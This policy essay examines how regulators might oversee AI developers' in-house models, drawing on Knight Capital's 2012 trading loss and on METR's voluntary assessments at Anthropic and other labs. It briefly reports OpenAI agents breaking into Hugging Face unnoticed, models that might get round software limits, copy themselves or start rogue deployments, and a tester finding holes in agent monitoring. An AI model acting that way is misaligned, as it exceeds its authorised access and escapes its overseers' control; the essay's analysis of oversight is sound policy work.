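Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its own software, according to a 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

Knight used the program to send orders to stock exchanges. Before a new trading scheme opened on 1 August, staff installed new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old function on, so when the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without tracking how many it had already filled.

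While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders to the market and traded about 397 million shares in 154 stocks. In 75 of those stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too. Knight needed emergency funding within days and merged with a competitor the next year.

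Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no written rule requiring a second technician to check the installation. A management-of-change procedure would have required someone to confirm that all eight servers matched before trading began.

The SEC could penalise Knight Capital over a trading program that nobody had sold, because the agency's market access rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, whatever software they use. The rule requires automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes, along with an annual review and a certificate from the chief executive. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The rule had been in full effect since 2011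 but did not prevent Knight's loss, mainly because Knight hadn't connected its limits to the program that went wrong.

Under EU rules that took effect in 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must tell its national authority that it does so. It must test its trading programs before use and after substantial updates, and introduce them under preset limits. It must also be able to cancel all its orders at once.

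In a more recent case, automatic limits stopped part of an error as it happened, but not all of it. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and several European markets fell briefly. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million. One case isn't enough to judge how well such controls work in general.

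These cases are relevant to AI because of their speed. A 72-hour reporting deadline would not have helped Knight, which had taken its full loss by midday. OpenAI's agents worked more slowly, but they still broke into Hugging Face before anyone at the company understood what was happening. Limits enforced by software, such as caps on how many agents can run together or restrictions on which outside servers they can reach, don't require anyone to notice a problem first. But a capable model might look for ways around them, which Knight's program could not do.

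### What AI regulators lack

Many of these rules work partly because the hazard is easy to measure. An inspector can weigh chlorine or measure radiation, and a bank can compare a model's forecasts with its actual profits and losses every day. AI regulators can measure training compute, but it is only loosely related to danger. They can also use test results, which are more relevant but less reliable. They can't simply wait for results, as a bank does, to check a forecast that an AI model will never commit sabotage.

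Scientists and engineers in the older industries also know more than AI developers about how their processes can fail. A laboratory can classify the risk of a modified bacterium largely from what scientists know about its parent. AI developers can't predict a new model's abilities from its predecessor as confidently, especially after changing the training method. Chemical engineers learned much of what they know from accidents such as the Flixborough explosion, but AI developers can't safely rely on learning from accidents when the harm might be irreversible.

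Experienced AI inspectors are scarce too. The NRC can hire people who have worked in power plants or on nuclear submarines, but the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for a few companies. There are far fewer frontier developers than nuclear plants, though, so a government would need only a small number of inspectors if it could recruit good ones.

Researchers disagree about which industries offer the most useful lessons. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) scored US agencies on five measures, including how many restrictions their rules contain, how many staff have doctorates and how heavily they fine large companies. The Environmental Protection Agency came first by a wide margin, followed by several financial regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ranked in the top few percent overall but around the middle for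 fines. The scores don't measure whether an agency's regulation makes anyone safer. Anderson-Samways and colleagues also tried to measure attention to rare disasters, which is probably the most relevant quality for AI, but abandoned the measure because the results weren't valid.

Stix and colleagues chose their comparisons by the kind of harm instead. They focused most on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, because harm from these can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. These comparisons point towards containment and limits on access more than towards the financial rules that score well in the other survey. They are a better match for the danger that an in-house model might copy itself or corrupt a successor, while Knight Capital is a closer match for faulty software that acts too fast for people to stop it.

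Not knowing exactly how dangerous a model is affects some duties much more than others. A developer can still record every change, investigate near misses and admit an inspector. But it can't set a safe limit for sabotage, and a regulator can't sensibly approve or refuse a model based on a limit that nobody knows how to choose.

In 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California recommended strict containment for genetic engineering experiments whose dangers they couldn't estimate. The US government issued demanding guidelines the next year, then relaxed them as laboratories gained experience and the feared accidents didn't happen. AI regulators could also start with strict containment and relax it as evidence accumulates. But the companies that would benefit from looser rules hold most of the evidence about in-house AI, whereas the biologists published much of theirs and other laboratories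 could repeat the experiments.

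## Whether regulators can verify what developers say about in-house use

Nobody outside a frontier developer can repeat what its staff do with an in-house model, so every proposal for regulating in-house use needs someone who can find out whether the company's account is true. Much of what outsiders have learned so far comes from METR, which has no legal powers and works inside companies only when they agree.

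### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which asks how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, came from METR's deepest access to a single company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use models for free, mostly to analyse the data. The assessment took about six person-months of work, whereas a nuclear plant normally has at least two resident inspectors all year.

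In October, while this work was under way, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR did see performance data for unreleased models, so part of the assessment depends on Anthropic's own measurements.

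METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

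When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. None of this establishes how quickly the models are improving at less clearly defined work. METR also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

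Readers can follow this argument but can't check much of it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A regulator would especially want the details of bottlenecks and forecasts, because they bear on whether research will speed up further.

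In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that METR had a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain about it. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the question, but other researchers could then have tried to settle it.

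The assessment also shows that a company taking part voluntarily can withdraw from part of the review. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the decision isn't evidence of a bad result. But California's SB 27 would cap the share of computing power that goes to frontier research, and officials could not enforce that cap if a company could end such a check.

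METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Inspectors with a legal right of entry could also be tempted by job offers, but their access would not depend on a company's invitation.

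### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In these reviews, METR starts from the company's own argument and asks whether the evidence supports it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, whether used inside or outside the company, was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what was withheld from the public. METR warned that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with the unredacted text, and found that Anthropic had mostly represented its evidence clearly.

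METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether models could automate research. In its May review, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

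METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its reasons included its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. That lack of reports was useful evidence only because Anthropic had released the model. If a model stays in-house, a reviewer who finds the developer's evidence inadequate will have much less other evidence.

Much of the February report relied on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic did not publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but did not consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. METR still expected the review to lead Anthropic to revise the public version.

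The most instructive disagreement was over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version of its August 2026 report, the company acknowledged that the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

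The public statement was probably not false, because the central estimate was below two. California's ban on misleading statements might well not have applied, since it excuses good-faith ones. But a reader of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

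The terms of these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have heard of the review. For the two documents METR published in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. This is a considerable improvement because readers can at least learn that something is missing.

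### The Frontier Risk Report and tests inside companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found that in-house agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. During the assessment, from 16 February to 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' written reasoning, which can show what a model did and why. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored their agents.

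According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report. METR says no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers can therefore judge the public report better than the November assessment, but the two aren't directly comparable, because evidence about research speed is probably more valuable to competitors than evidence about whether agents misbehave.

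METR's report came out about two months after the assessment ended, and companies had newer models by then. METR also depended on the four developers to say which internal model was their most capable. An outsider can test the model a company provides, but needs access to the company's servers to confirm that there isn't a better one.

Direct tests can reveal weaknesses that a company doesn't know about and so couldn't have documented. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In 2026, outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, according to METR's *Updates*, and OpenAI has since widened that monitoring.

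Nearly all of this work needed the developer's consent, so it provides little evidence about companies that refuse, and perhaps little about the parts of cooperative companies that reviewers don't see. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter, draws on the Frontier Risk Report to argue that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory. The report is better evidence that such evaluations are feasible than that they would work on an unwilling company. METR's staff relied on employees to explain the data, and a hostile company could answer every question accurately without helping much.

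Outsiders can learn only a little about in-house use without a developer's consent. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used that figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation depends on a number Anthropic chose to publish, and it assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

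### Employees and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can tell outsiders what a company leaves out of its reports, if they feel safe doing so. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

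The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Either way, the dispute exposes a weakness in outside reviews. They depend on employees speaking freely to evaluators, but companies also need some rules on handling secrets. Staff who think they could be fired for a misjudged conversation may give evaluators only the safest answers.

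Whistleblower law may not do much to protect employees who talk to outside evaluators. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but METR, an outside evaluator, is neither. Legislators could extend the protection to disclosures to an approved evaluator. They could also require the company and the evaluator to agree in writing, before work starts, on what staff may discuss. Such an agreement would be more useful under California's AB 1, which would put evaluators inside companies, where they would routinely talk to employees.

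### Powers to demand information

A legal right to demand documents would make officials less dependent on the company's consent. The EU AI Office has such a right, at least over the models the EU AI Act covers. The usual difficulty is knowing what to ask for, and voluntary reviews can help. METR's table of redacted evidence, for example, is close to a list of documents worth requesting.

Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November 2026 to request the full METR report. On 4 December the company's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused to supply the report or the omitted information in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied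 that day, in a letter with the same title, that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

The British government's access also appears to depend on developers' goodwill. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister said the AI Security Institute "maintains strong relationships with frontier AI developers" and tests the most capable models before deployment. Developers might never offer a model for testing if they don't deploy it.

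Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the U.S. Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could produce the unredacted report and the data behind it, but would be less useful for questions the company hasn't studied. For example, if nobody had measured how computing power was divided between capabilities and safety, officials would need the power to order a measurement or make one themselves.

Registration helps less than either of these powers. METR's reviews involved companies that were already well known, so a register of developers like New York's would have added nothing. A register of models, like the one annawang proposes, where developers would file hashes, would be more useful. But it would not show what the models could do or what staff used them for, so auditors would still need the kind of evidence METR collected.

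### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of the information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Anthropic added a third reason for the November redactions, that the evidence could speed up other AI developers. That reason is partly self-serving, but people who want AI research to slow down also have cause to accept it, because a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace could help its competitors do the same.

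Secrecy also hurts the company, which may be unable to show its best evidence. After Claude Mythos Preview showed a large jump in ability, Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people involved. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that this was also the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly".

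The three reasons don't justify the same amount of secrecy. Concern about competitors is a reason not to publish, but it applies only weakly to a regulator that keeps documents confidential. Concern about theft still applies, because a thief can steal a regulator's or an evaluator's copy. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own in an August update. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

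Several arrangements could reduce these dangers. Officials could read the most sensitive evidence on the developer's computers, which avoids making another copy. Charnock and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements with outside reviewers. They also suggest telling regulators first how in-house models relate to public ones, then publishing the information after a short delay. A delay works well for facts that lose their commercial value quickly, such as the existence of a training run, but less well for a training method that competitors could still use a year later.

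For that kind of evidence, governments could vet auditors much as they vet people who handle military secrets. The auditors would see everything but publish only their conclusions. They would have to be experts, and there are few to choose from. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, one of its writers has joined the state office that receives developers' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the companies they evaluate. A waiting period before auditors could take jobs at those companies would also help, though it might discourage some good candidates.

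Cleared auditors could satisfy a regulator without satisfying other scientists. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Publication lets scientists outside the companies judge whether an evaluator is competent or too friendly. It also lets developers learn from one another's safety work, since sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult.

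Cotra also doubts that verification is the right goal yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. An auditor can check a claim that people review 80 percent of the changes to a training process. But if a company says only that its oversight is "robust", even an auditor with full access to its records won't know what would count against the claim. Rules that require specific figures would make confidential audits more useful. Developers could also publish some of those figures, such as the share of changes that people review, without explaining how they train their models.
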